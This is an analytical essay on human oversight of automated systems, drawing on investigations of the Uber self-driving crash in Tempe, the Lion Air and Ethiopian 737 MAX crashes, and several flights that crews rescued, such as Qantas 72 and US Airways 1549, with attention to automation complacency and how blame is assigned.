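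The operator of the Washington metro train saw the danger too late to stop, and the pilots of flight 447 could not make sense of their instruments. The operator in Tempe was not paying attention to the road. She had a clear view and enough time to react, and the board ruled out her experience and knowledge of the system as factors. She also had full authority, since touching the brake or turning the wheel would have disengaged the automation immediately.

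The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed this route 73 times with the system driving, which may have made looking away seem safe. But people in the monitoring experiments neglected one assigned task while doing others, whereas she neglected hers to watch a show, which was forbidden. Complacency can help explain why she thought she could watch it, but not why she chose to break the rule.

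### From two operators to one

When the operator in Tempe joined Uber in June 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, and the other recorded events on a laptop. That autumn, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. A new tablet had made recording simpler, and using one operator per car let the company run more cars. She had begun her training in the job of recording events and switched to working alone on 25 October. Other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

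The second person had helped watch the road and, in the board's view, served as a reminder to the first of what the job required. An operator would probably not have streamed a show for 39 minutes beside a colleague whose job was to note anything unusual. Removing the second person also meant that the operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, though the tablet was not what distracted her on the night of the crash.

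With the second person gone, Uber could still check whether operators were watching by using the camera that faced the driver's seat in every car. But supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators in these reviews who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary policy classed using a phone while operating a vehicle as grounds for dismissal. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in Tempe. She had no disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

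Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no manager whose only job was safety. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also responsible for safety. The rule on phone use was part of a larger booklet, and operators did not sign it separately.

### What the board found and what the court decided

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed to the crash by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona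 Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing. The state required no application or safety plan from companies that tested with a person in the car.

Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He applied the term "automation complacency" to both the operator's behaviour and Uber's decision to remove the second person because the tests were going well. This wider use is helpful because managers who see few failures can also stop checking.

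The criminal case was much narrower. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Nobody else faced a criminal charge. The French appeal court did almost the opposite in the case of flight 447, convicting the airline and the manufacturer.

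The two outcomes in Arizona are compatible because the board was not assigning legal blame. But a court punished only the operator among the parties in the board's account, and she had no say in the braking design or the staffing.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish had described this pattern before the crash, in a paper she first presented at a conference in 2015. The published version, *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation, because the blame falls on the nearest person even if that person had limited control over what happened.

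Elish's argument concerns public perceptions of blame more than legal liability. Automation spreads control among designers, managers and operators, but responsibility often stays with the operator. Regulators and manufacturers treat the machine as safer than the person until something goes wrong, and then expect the person to rescue it. Elish does not think responsibility stays with the operator after every accident. She cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, as a counterexample. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became widely known.

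Elish applies the idea to the Tempe crash. News coverage turned to the operator soon after video of her looking down became public, and the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but charges against the operator were possible. Elish questions whether the job was reasonable, given how badly people perform when they have to take over suddenly from automation.

The operator's duty to watch is a serious problem for Elish's argument. Uber paid her to monitor the road, trained her for three weeks, taught her the system's limitations and banned phones. Arizona law also prohibits drivers from watching video. The pilots of flight 447, another of Elish's examples, were trying to save their aircraft, while the operator in Tempe was not trying to do her task. No sudden handover would have been necessary if she had been watching. Elish wrote before the board's final report, when it was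 less certain that the phone had distracted the operator.

This reply justifies holding the operator responsible for not watching, but not holding only her responsible. "Limited control" describes her position in the test programme well, but not her last few seconds, when she could have stopped the car. Uber's managers also had a duty to find out whether their only remaining safeguard was working, and they had the recordings to do it.

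The case also shows that giving someone the job of monitoring does not ensure that they will do it. Monitoring was this operator's main task, and she had fewer competing duties than a pilot or a ship's officer, but she still did not watch. Uber had already caught 18 other operators breaking a rule despite the threat of dismissal. Nobody can calculate from that number how common the problem was, because Uber made few checks, usually after a complaint. But Uber could tell from those cases, before the crash, that it could not assume its operators were watching.

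Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also limited time in that seat to four hours per shift. Pennsylvania had by then issued guidance calling for a second operator, or extra training for a single one, in tests above 25 mph. Arizona had added no such requirement when the NTSB published its report, so another company could still test there as Uber had, with a single operator whom nobody monitored.

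## Lion Air's 737 MAX in 2018, with the same fault and two crews

Like Uber's braking design, which depended on an operator who was watching the road, Boeing's 737 MAX depended on pilots who would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the tail. On 28 October 2018, the crew of Lion Air flight 043, from Denpasar in Bali to Jakarta, faced that problem and landed safely. The next morning, a different crew faced the same problem after taking the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about eleven minutes after take-off, and all 189 people aboard died.

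The same misaligned sensor caused both emergencies, and its error was about the same each time. Two crews rarely face the same fault in the same aircraft on consecutive flights, so these flights allow a more direct comparison of crews than most accidents do.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and at high angles of attack their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing's remedy included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. A pilot's control column moves only the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the stabilizer. Trimming means setting the stabilizer so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. If the stabilizer is badly out of trim, the elevators may not be able to overcome it.

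MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor's reading was too high, an electric motor turned the stabilizer nose-down for up to about ten seconds. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. Boeing expected pilots to trim the aircraft fully back to neutral each time. If the sensor always read too high, the cycle could continue indefinitely.

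Pilots could stop MCAS with two cutout switches near the thrust levers, which disconnected the trim motor and left them to trim by turning a wheel by hand. Extending the flaps also kept MCAS from operating. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted any automatic nose-down trim, but this did not stop MCAS. Boeing had disabled the safeguard while MCAS was active because MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling. The flight manuals and pilot training did not mention MCAS.

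### A replacement sensor, 21 degrees out

In its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Indonesia's safety board, the Komite Nasional Keselamatan Transportasi (KNKT), traced the fault to a repair. The captain's speed and altitude displays had failed several times since 26 October. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor with a reconditioned one that read about 21 degrees too high.

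The engineer said the new sensor had passed its installation test, but he had not recorded the readings. He gave investigators photographs of the test, but they turned out to show a different aircraft. When the NTSB and Boeing later fitted a deliberately misaligned sensor to another aircraft, the same test method exposed the error.

An "AOA DISAGREE" message should also have appeared in the cockpit when the two sensors differed by 10 degrees or more. Boeing had meant every 737 MAX to have this message, but the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge. About 20% of airlines had bought the gauge, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

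### Flight 043

Three pilots sat in the cockpit of flight 043, including an off-duty first officer, also qualified on the 737 MAX, who was travelling in the spare seat. The engineer had told the captain about the new sensor, and the captain mentioned it in his briefing.

As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's stick shaker began vibrating his control column, the warning for an approaching stall. It continued for the whole flight of about 96 minutes. A message also warned that the left and right airspeed readings disagreed. The captain kept the nose at 15 degrees and left the thrust at its take-off setting. He compared the displays, decided his own was wrong, and gave control to the first officer, whose display was correct.

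The captain then carried out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. As he looked down to pick up the handbook, the third pilot told him the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was heavy, and the captain told him to trim. A few seconds after each correction, the stabilizer moved nose-down again by itself. After three such movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back.

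The captain concluded that he had a runaway stabilizer, a fault for which 737 pilots memorise a drill, and used the cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. A few minutes later he turned the motor back on, and the nose-down trim returned almost immediately. He disconnected the motor again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. He didn't know that MCAS existed, but to stop it he only had to see that the stabilizer was moving without a command and remember how to disconnect the motor.

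Press accounts gave the third pilot a larger part than KNKT's account did. Earlier reports had said that he helped disable the system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) said his presence "seems to have been crucial". In KNKT's account, he warned of the dive, and the captain made the diagnosis and moved the switches. The third pilot later watched the flight path, listened to the radio, checked that nobody had skipped a checklist item and worked out figures for the landing. He also asked whether they should go back to Denpasar.

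His warning came while the captain was looking down, so it may have saved valuable seconds. But the first officer could feel the heavy column and would probably have spoken up soon. KNKT also had to rely largely on the pilots' recollections of what they said and noticed, so it is hard to measure one person's contribution.

The captain continued to Jakarta because the aircraft was controllable, the weather was good and none of his three checklists included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. Boeing had records of 27 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which a 737's stick shaker activated. Crews turned back on 18 of them, diverted on three and continued on five, including this one. KNKT called it "highly unusual" to continue with both an active stick shaker and a runaway stabilizer.

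### What the log left out

After landing, the captain wrote in the maintenance log that the airspeed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a warning light for the control column's artificial feel had come on. He did not mention the stick shaker, the runaway stabilizer, the cutout switches or the manual trimming. The switches were back in their normal position by then, so their position would not have shown the next engineer that the crew had used them.

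Working from those entries, the engineer in Jakarta flushed the left-hand pressure sensors, cleaned an electrical connector, tested both systems and released the aircraft at 02:30 local time. The troubleshooting procedures for disagreeing speeds and altitudes did not require a test of the angle-of-attack readings, so they would not have led him to the fault even if he had completed every step. A working AOA DISAGREE message would have led him to a procedure that required this test.

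The captain gave a little more information in his electronic safety report, where he wrote that the speed trim system, which included MCAS, was "running to the wrong direction". He also sent this text to the duty manager for pilots, who was in Saudi Arabia and thought it described a routine fault. The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 08:30, two hours after flight 610 crashed.

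The second crew could have read in the log about the warnings that flight 043's captain had entered and the work done in Jakarta. The log also had earlier entries about the repeated failures of the speed and altitude displays and the Denpasar engineer's plan to replace the angle-of-attack sensor. The cockpit voice recorder picked up the pilots discussing deferred maintenance before departure, but none of the previous flight's problems. The log had no record that the aircraft had repeatedly pushed its own nose down or that the cutout switches had stopped it.

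### Flight 610

The captain of flight 610 had 6,028 flying hours and the first officer 5,174. The left stick shaker again started at take-off, and the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The captain kept flying the plane himself, although the false warnings were on his side. At 06:21:37 he asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer did not respond.

When the flaps finished retracting at 06:22:33, the stabilizer moved nose-down for about ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps again and trimmed the nose up. MCAS could not operate for about two minutes while the flaps were out. The flaps then went back up without any recorded discussion, and MCAS started again at 06:25:27.

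Over the next five minutes it activated 21 times. Each time, nose-up trim from the control wheel countered it, and the aircraft stayed close to 5,000 feet. Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist. He told the captain there wasn't one, although it was on the second line of the index on the handbook's cover. He began reading it three minutes and 40 seconds after the captain's first request.

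The first officer, who was also handling the radio, reported a flight control problem, but the crew did not declare an emergency. After his report, air traffic control gave them eight heading instructions. The pilots could not complete the checklist because it required them to compare airspeeds while the aircraft was stable and in trim, which it never was.

At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning that he had been trimming almost continuously. The next time MCAS operated, for eight seconds, the first officer applied nose-up trim for one second. His later corrections were also too short. He pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force and said that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain replied, "it's ok". The recording ended about a minute after the first officer took control.

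| | Flight 043 | Flight 610 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in left sensor | About 21 degrees | About 21 degrees |
| People in cockpit | Three pilots | Two pilots |
| Knowledge of earlier faults | Captain knew about the new sensor | No recorded discussion |
| Pilot flying | First officer, with correct display | Captain, with false display, until the last minute |
| Response to nose-down trim | Cutout switches, then trim by hand | Repeated electric trim |
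| Outcome | Landed after about 96 minutes | Crashed after about 11 minutes |

Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can mask a fault by correcting for it. Here the captain's corrections hid the fault from the first officer, who was busy with the handbook. KNKT could not determine whether the captain did not realise how much he was trimming, was too busy to explain it, or assumed that the first officer would know what to do.

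The first officer's flying skills may be another explanation. Examiners had repeatedly noted that he had trouble handling the aircraft, and KNKT considered Lion Air's extra briefings and practice ineffective. But the captain, who handled the trim well, did not use the cutout switches either in the eight minutes between the first MCAS activation and his request for the first officer to take over. One reason may be that MCAS stopped whenever he trimmed against it, so the stabilizer never ran continuously. Some automatic trim is also normal on a 737 after take-off. On flight 043, the captain had handed the flying to his first officer and could watch how the stabilizer moved.

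### The pilot in Boeing's safety assessment

Before the FAA approves an airliner's design, the manufacturer must assess how dangerous each possible failure would be. The more severe the rating, the more protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined what Boeing had assumed about pilots in reaching that rating.

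Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It expected them to trim away any heavy force on the column immediately and, if the stabilizer kept moving, to follow the memorised drill for a runaway. In its guidance, the FAA also told manufacturers to assume that a pilot takes "immediate action" to relieve such forces.

The guidance the NTSB quoted did not define "immediate" in seconds. In 2020, a US House committee that had investigated the aircraft reported that the usual assumption was four seconds. It also reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic. On flight 610, the first nose-up trim came about eleven seconds after the stabilizer began to move.

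Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots felt the column get heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that might cause this, because it wanted to test how pilots responded to the movement, whatever the cause. The simulator pilots therefore dealt with the stabilizer movement alone, without the stick shaker and the speed and altitude warnings that both Lion Air crews faced at the same time.

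The additional alerts made the assumption unsafe because they drew pilots' attention to other problems. Pilots respond to a stick shaker by lowering the nose, which MCAS was already doing. The speed warning has its own memorised steps and a long checklist. Both Lion Air captains started with the unreliable airspeed, which was reasonable because that problem appeared first. The NTSB cited research in which competing alerts narrowed people's attention and delayed their responses, and compared this with the confusing messages on Air France 447.

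The successful crew did not behave as Boeing had assumed either. The captain of flight 043 moved the cutout switches only after repeated nose-down movements, and more than two minutes after making an urgency call about his instruments. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on both Lion Air flights and a later Ethiopian flight differed from Boeing's assumptions. The successful crew's response is stronger evidence against those assumptions than the crashes alone, because nobody can blame it on a weak crew.

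KNKT reached a similar conclusion. DW quotes its finding that the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect". KNKT also found, in a passage AirInsight reproduces, that Lion Air's pilots had not practised the runaway stabilizer drill again when they moved to the 737 MAX. The elevators alone could not overcome the accumulated nose-down trim, although Boeing had assumed they could.

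The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that a failure could set off, on other airliners as well as the 737 MAX. It asked for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that direct a crew to the most urgent action.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive about the 737 MAX. The agency warned that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and instructed pilots to set the trim cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the switches but still crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard.

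Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. The stick shaker started, and after the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for nine seconds. The captain only partly reversed this. He fully countered a second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and moved them.

Switching off the trim motor stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim the pilots needed to reverse its earlier inputs. They tried to trim by hand but could not. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the high speed increased the air loads on the stabilizer, making the trim wheel harder to turn. About 32 seconds before the crash, someone evidently switched the motor back on. Two brief nose-up inputs followed, then MCAS operated again and the aircraft dived.

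The crew therefore knew of the right procedure and carried out its central step. They would have had a much better chance if they had trimmed the aircraft back to neutral before using the switches, and reduced thrust. The FAA's directive mentioned only in a note that pilots could use electric trim first. The crew had to remember this while pulling hard on a shaking column.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

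Under international rules, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation and controls the release of information. Sumwalt (2019) told a US Senate subcommittee in *The State of Airline Safety* that the country that designed the aircraft has a right to take part. The NTSB therefore took part in Ethiopia's investigation, and the French BEA read the flight recorders.

Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau published its final report in December 2022. The bureau named repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause, said they had made the aircraft unrecoverable, and criticised Boeing's design and training material. Soon after the crash, Ethiopia's transport minister had said that the pilots followed the manufacturer's procedures but still could not control the aircraft.

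The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but thought the report paid too little attention to the crew. It argued that the pilots could have recovered by managing thrust and trim according to existing procedures. The BEA also found the analysis of crew performance inadequate and thought the pilots' actions and poor coordination had contributed to the crash, particularly before MCAS first operated. The NTSB published its comments itself, complaining that Ethiopia had left them out of the report and linked instead to an outdated version.

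Each side had an interest in the findings. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and the NTSB was commenting on an American aircraft, although it had already criticised Boeing's and the FAA's assessment of it. The NTSB and the BEA have the better case for including the crew's actions. The thrust setting and the incomplete trimming affected the outcome of the flight, and a report that neglects them gives other airlines less to train for. "Unrecoverable" is probably true of the final dive but hard to defend for the whole flight, since the crew of flight 043 recovered from similar commands.

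The NTSB's claim that proper management would have saved flight 302 is compatible with its earlier argument, in a 2019 report, that designers should not count on proper management when a failure sets off several alarms. A crew can make mistakes that contribute to a crash, and the designer can still be responsible for assuming that they wouldn't.

### What changed

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX after the Ethiopian crash. Boeing announced in October 2019 that MCAS would operate only if both sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading. Its movement would always be small enough for a pilot to override with the column. The FAA approved a revised design with these limits in November 2020 and also required a working AOA DISAGREE message. These changes leave the crew less to correct and make the fault easier to identify.

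Pilots could previously move from the older 737 to the MAX after a short computer course. The FAA now required simulator training before they flew it, including practice with a false angle-of-attack reading and with trimming by hand. This training addresses the weakness KNKT identified with the runaway drill. The earlier experiments on surprise suggest it is less certain how well the training prepares a crew for an unexpected failure years later.

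In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers making a significant change to an existing design to assess how a failure affects the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times. The Act also required newly certified airliners to have alerting systems that help crews decide what to do first. In 2022 Congress exempted the 737 MAX versions not yet certified from that requirement, on condition that Boeing add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stick-shaker warning.

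The word "realistic" is better than "immediate", but the law doesn't specify how to measure what is realistic. A simulator test can still overestimate how well pilots respond if they know what is coming or if the test leaves out the other alarms.

### How much one pair of flights can show

Flight 043 proves that a crew could survive this fault without knowing about MCAS. The first crew had an extra pilot, a warning about the sensor and a captain who handed control to the pilot whose display was correct. The second crew had a first officer with known weaknesses and was interrupted more often by radio calls. Changing any one of these factors might have changed the result, but two flights are too few to show which mattered most.

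The two Lion Air flights don't show how often crews recover from this fault. One crew out of two landed, or one out of three with the Ethiopian flight, but investigators studied flight 043 in detail only because the same aircraft crashed the next day. If the engineer in Jakarta had replaced the sensor, the only records of the fault on flight 043 would probably have been an incomplete log entry and a safety report that nobody had followed up.

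The clearest lesson from the two flights concerns the information that was not passed between them. The first crew had learned by experience that the stabilizer moved by itself and that two switches stopped it. This was the most useful information anyone had about the aircraft, but the second crew did not have it when they took off seven hours after the first crew landed.

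## Four flights that their crews saved

Some rescues involved serious enough damage, injuries or danger that safety boards investigated them without a later crash, like Lion Air 610's, to prompt them. In October 2008 the flight computers of a Qantas A330 pitched it down twice in cruise. In January 2009 a US Airways A320 lost thrust in both engines over New York. An engine burst on a Qantas A380 in November 2010, and in February 2023 a FedEx cargo flight nearly landed on top of an airliner at Austin, Texas.

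Nobody died on any of these flights. Each crew did something no system on board could have done, although its actions mattered more on some flights than on others.

### A river instead of a runway

US Airways flight 1549 left New York's LaGuardia airport on the afternoon of 15 January 2009 with 155 people aboard. About two minutes later, at roughly 2,800 feet, the Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. It landed on the Hudson River three and a half minutes later. Five people were seriously injured.

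The first officer, who had only 37 hours on the A320, was flying when the birds struck. Captain Chesley Sullenberger, who had nearly 20,000 flying hours, took the controls and asked him to find the checklist for failure of both engines. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the checklist assumed a failure above 20,000 feet, where a crew has much longer to restart the engines. The pilots ran out of time during the first of its three parts. But Sullenberger had started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail that generates electricity, without waiting to reach that step in the checklist. This kept the flight computers in their normal mode, with full protection against a stall.

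Air traffic controllers offered runways at LaGuardia and at Teterboro in New Jersey. Sullenberger told them he could not reach either airport.

When the NTSB released its evidence in May 2010, MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that tests showed Captain Sullenberger could have made it back to LaGuardia, but this was true only if he had turned at once. In an Airbus simulator, pilots tried to reach a runway after losing both engines at the same point. They landed successfully in eight of 15 usable attempts: five of seven on LaGuardia's runway 13, two of six on its runway 22, and one of two at Teterboro. These pilots knew what was about to happen and turned towards the airport immediately. The investigators also tried a return to runway 13 after a 35-second delay, to allow time to recognise the failure and decide what to do, but that attempt failed.

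One delayed attempt cannot show exactly how long the crew had. But nearly half of the immediate turns also failed, and on the real flight a failed turn could have brought the aircraft down among New York's buildings. HeraldNet's *Safety board weighs lessons from Hudson River ditching* reported that the aircraft would "barely" have completed an immediate return. Airbus told the board that a return was technically feasible but that the pilots had made the right decision. The NTSB agreed that ditching gave the best chance of survival (AINonline, 2010).

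A machine might not have needed 35 seconds, so the trials leave open whether a future automatic system could do better. The A320's autopilot could follow a route and fly an approach, but no system on board could compare two airports with a river and choose the place where a small error would do the least harm.

The flight computers helped with the landing. In the last 150 feet the aircraft was flying more slowly than Sullenberger intended, and the envelope protection became active. Near the water he pulled the side-stick fully back to soften the impact. Without the protection, this could have stalled the aircraft.

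The protection also limited the captain by damping his nose-up commands, so the nose rose less than the wing would have allowed. The aircraft hit the water descending at 12.5 feet a second, although its certification for ditching assumed 3.5. The impact damaged the rear fuselage, water poured in, and nobody could use the rafts at the back. The NTSB attributed the hard landing partly to the low speed, and the low speed to the captain's extreme workload. It also wanted airlines to teach pilots that the protection can weaken their inputs.

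Few pilots could have met the certification standard anyway. In simulated ditchings, 11 of 12 attempts reached the water at too steep an angle, and only an Airbus test pilot managed the shallow descent that the standard assumed. The FAA had approved the design without establishing whether pilots could fly that descent without engine power.

### When the protection was wrong

Three months before envelope protection helped Sullenberger, it injured people on Qantas flight 72. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. Three units supplied air data, such as speed and angle of attack, to its other systems. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traced the emergency to one unit that had begun sending brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes after the spikes began, the flight control computers responded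 to false angle-of-attack readings by pitching the aircraft down.

Airbus had programmed the computers to reject such errors. If one sensor's reading suddenly differed from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it as real. They then lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening. The ATSB found that at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured, and that 12 of the people aboard were seriously injured.

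The autopilot had disconnected when the spikes began, so the captain was already flying by hand. He pulled back on the side-stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. FlightGlobal reported that the command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds, long enough to throw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

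Each of the computers' commands ended by itself, not because the captain overpowered it. His main contribution was flying the aircraft safely for about the next 50 minutes while many of its instruments and alarms were wrong. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a study by the US government's Volpe Center for the FAA, describes messages that kept returning and scrolling down the screen, so that the crew could not clear them. The captain noticed that the first officer's displays were working properly and used them, along with the standby instruments. He decided that none of the cautions needed urgent action and called the first officer back from a rest break. The crew never worked out the cause of the faults, but before landing at Learmonth, in Western Australia, the captain checked that the aircraft responded normally to the controls.

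Air France 447 was also an A330, and its pilots also heard a stall warning that did not seem to fit the situation. A general habit of distrusting automation would not have saved both flights, because ignoring the warning was right on the Qantas flight but fatal on the Air France one. The Qantas captain could work out which information was false because only one of his aircraft's three data units had failed, and he could compare its readings with those of the other two in daylight and good weather. The Air France pilots were in cloud at night, and ice had blocked several speed probes at nearly the same time.

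Pilots could limit the consequences of the fault, but preventing the pitch-down required new software. Airbus has since redesigned how the computers process angle-of-attack data, and the ATSB was confident that the same accident would not happen again.

### A list of failures that kept growing

On 4 November 2010, Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 carrying 440 passengers, was climbing through 7,000 feet out of Singapore when one of its four engines burst. The ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013) traced the failure to a badly made oil pipe that had cracked and leaked. The resulting fire caused a turbine disc to break up. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, fragments went through the wing, tearing open a fuel tank and cutting bundles of electrical wiring.

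The crew knew immediately that an engine had failed, but took far longer to establish what else the fragments had damaged. An Airbus displays faults on a central screen with the actions the crew should take. On this flight, new messages kept appearing while the pilots were still dealing with earlier ones. Some came back after the crew had dealt with them, and others disappeared before anyone could act. Nobody has a reliable count of the messages, partly because the voice recorder had overwritten the start of the emergency. The pilots flew a holding pattern near the airport for 50 minutes while they worked through them.

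The crew tried to understand and verify each message before acting on it, and eventually began to doubt some of the instructions. They refused to follow an on-screen instruction to move fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance. Passengers had reported fuel leaking from the wing, and the crew had seen the leak themselves. Chandra and colleagues judge the refusal correct because of the damage to the tank. The computers could measure the imbalance but did not account for the possibility that the transfer might send good fuel out through a hole.

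The captain also shifted his attention from tracking everything that had failed to working out what still worked and whether it was enough to fly and land the aircraft. The landing-distance software at first gave no result. The crew reviewed their entries, removed a correction for a wet runway because the runway was dry, and got a result that left about 100 metres to spare. They tested the controls before the approach. When the autopilot disconnected for the second time, the captain left it off and flew by hand. The aircraft landed an hour and 50 minutes after the engine burst and stopped with about 150 metres of runway left.

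Then one of the remaining engines would not shut down, and fuel was leaking near very hot brakes. The crew kept the passengers aboard for about 50 minutes while firefighters dealt with the fuel, then had them leave by stairs. Nobody was hurt.

The ATSB praised the pilots for managing the event "in accordance with standard operating procedures and practices". They followed most of the instructions on the screen, which helped them find failures they could not have seen from the cockpit. They could safely refuse the instruction to transfer fuel because they had checked it against evidence from outside the system.

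### A silhouette in the fog

The emergency at Austin on 4 February 2023 began when a controller wrongly expected a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 to take off before a FedEx Boeing 767 landed on the same runway. It was still dark, and fog hid the Southwest aircraft from the control tower. The NTSB's *Runway Incursion and Overflight* (2024) found that when the Southwest crew reported ready, the controller assumed their aircraft was waiting at the edge of the runway, but it was still 550 feet short of the waiting line.

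| Time | FedEx distance from runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:38:58 | 3.9 miles | Controller clears Southwest to take off |
| 06:39:29 | about 2.7 miles | FedEx crew ask whether they are still cleared to land |
| 06:39:55 | 1.5 miles | Southwest stops on the runway |
| 06:40:10 | 0.8 miles | Controller asks whether Southwest is moving |
| 06:40:29 | over the start of the runway | FedEx adds power to climb away |

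Southwest's pilots knew that another aircraft was close behind them, but they did not tell the controller that, because of the freezing fog, they would stop on the runway to run up their engines. They were stationary for 19 seconds. When the controller asked about their progress, the captain replied "rollin' now", though the aircraft had not yet moved.

The FedEx pilots had heard the take-off clearance on the radio and were worried. The controller had assured them that the 737 would leave before they arrived. The first officer's job during the approach was to monitor the instruments, but he also looked outside because he was concerned about the 737. At about 150 feet he saw a white light and then the outline of the 737, and called for the captain to abandon the landing. The captain could see only fog, but he relied on the first officer's call and climbed. At the closest point the aircraft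 were 150 to 170 feet apart, less than the length of the 767.

FedEx was using a category III approach, a procedure for very low visibility in which an autopilot normally guides the aircraft onto the runway. The autopilot follows radio beams and cannot detect another aircraft in the way. Both aircraft had a collision avoidance system that can instruct pilots to climb or descend, but not below 1,000 feet. The manufacturer's simulation indicated that the Southwest crew's display would have silently marked the FedEx aircraft as nearby traffic about half a minute before the go-around.

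NTSB chair Homendy told an NTSB (2023) meeting on runway safety that she believed the two FedEx pilots had "prevented a disaster". The pilots had caught a controller's mistake, which Southwest's crew had made worse. Equipment that tracks aircraft on the ground and warns controllers of conflicts might have detected the problem sooner. Some larger airports have it, but Austin did not, and the airport's air traffic manager told investigators that it would have prevented the incident. The NTSB recommended installing it at more airports and repeated its call for alerts that go directly to pilots, which it had first requested in 2000.

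### What made the rescues possible

Chandra and colleagues looked for patterns in five accidents that the FAA had selected. Three were the flights that landed at Learmonth, on the Hudson and at Singapore. The other two were the fatal 737 MAX flights, Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302. The researchers treated each crew's response as a sequence of decisions rather than marking individual actions right or wrong. They concluded that experienced crews managed better and that time pressure probably made responses worse.

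The table sets out the conditions on the four rescued flights.

| | Qantas 72 | US Airways 1549 | Qantas 32 | FedEx at Austin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | About 50 minutes to landing | Three and a half minutes | An hour and 50 minutes | A minute after first asking, seconds after the sighting |
| Pilots in the crew | Three | Two | Five | Two, with an off-duty pilot aboard |
| View outside | Daylight, good weather | Daylight, good visibility | Daylight, good weather | Darkness and fog |
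| Still working | Engines, controls, two data units | Controls and electricity | Three engines, reduced controls | Everything |

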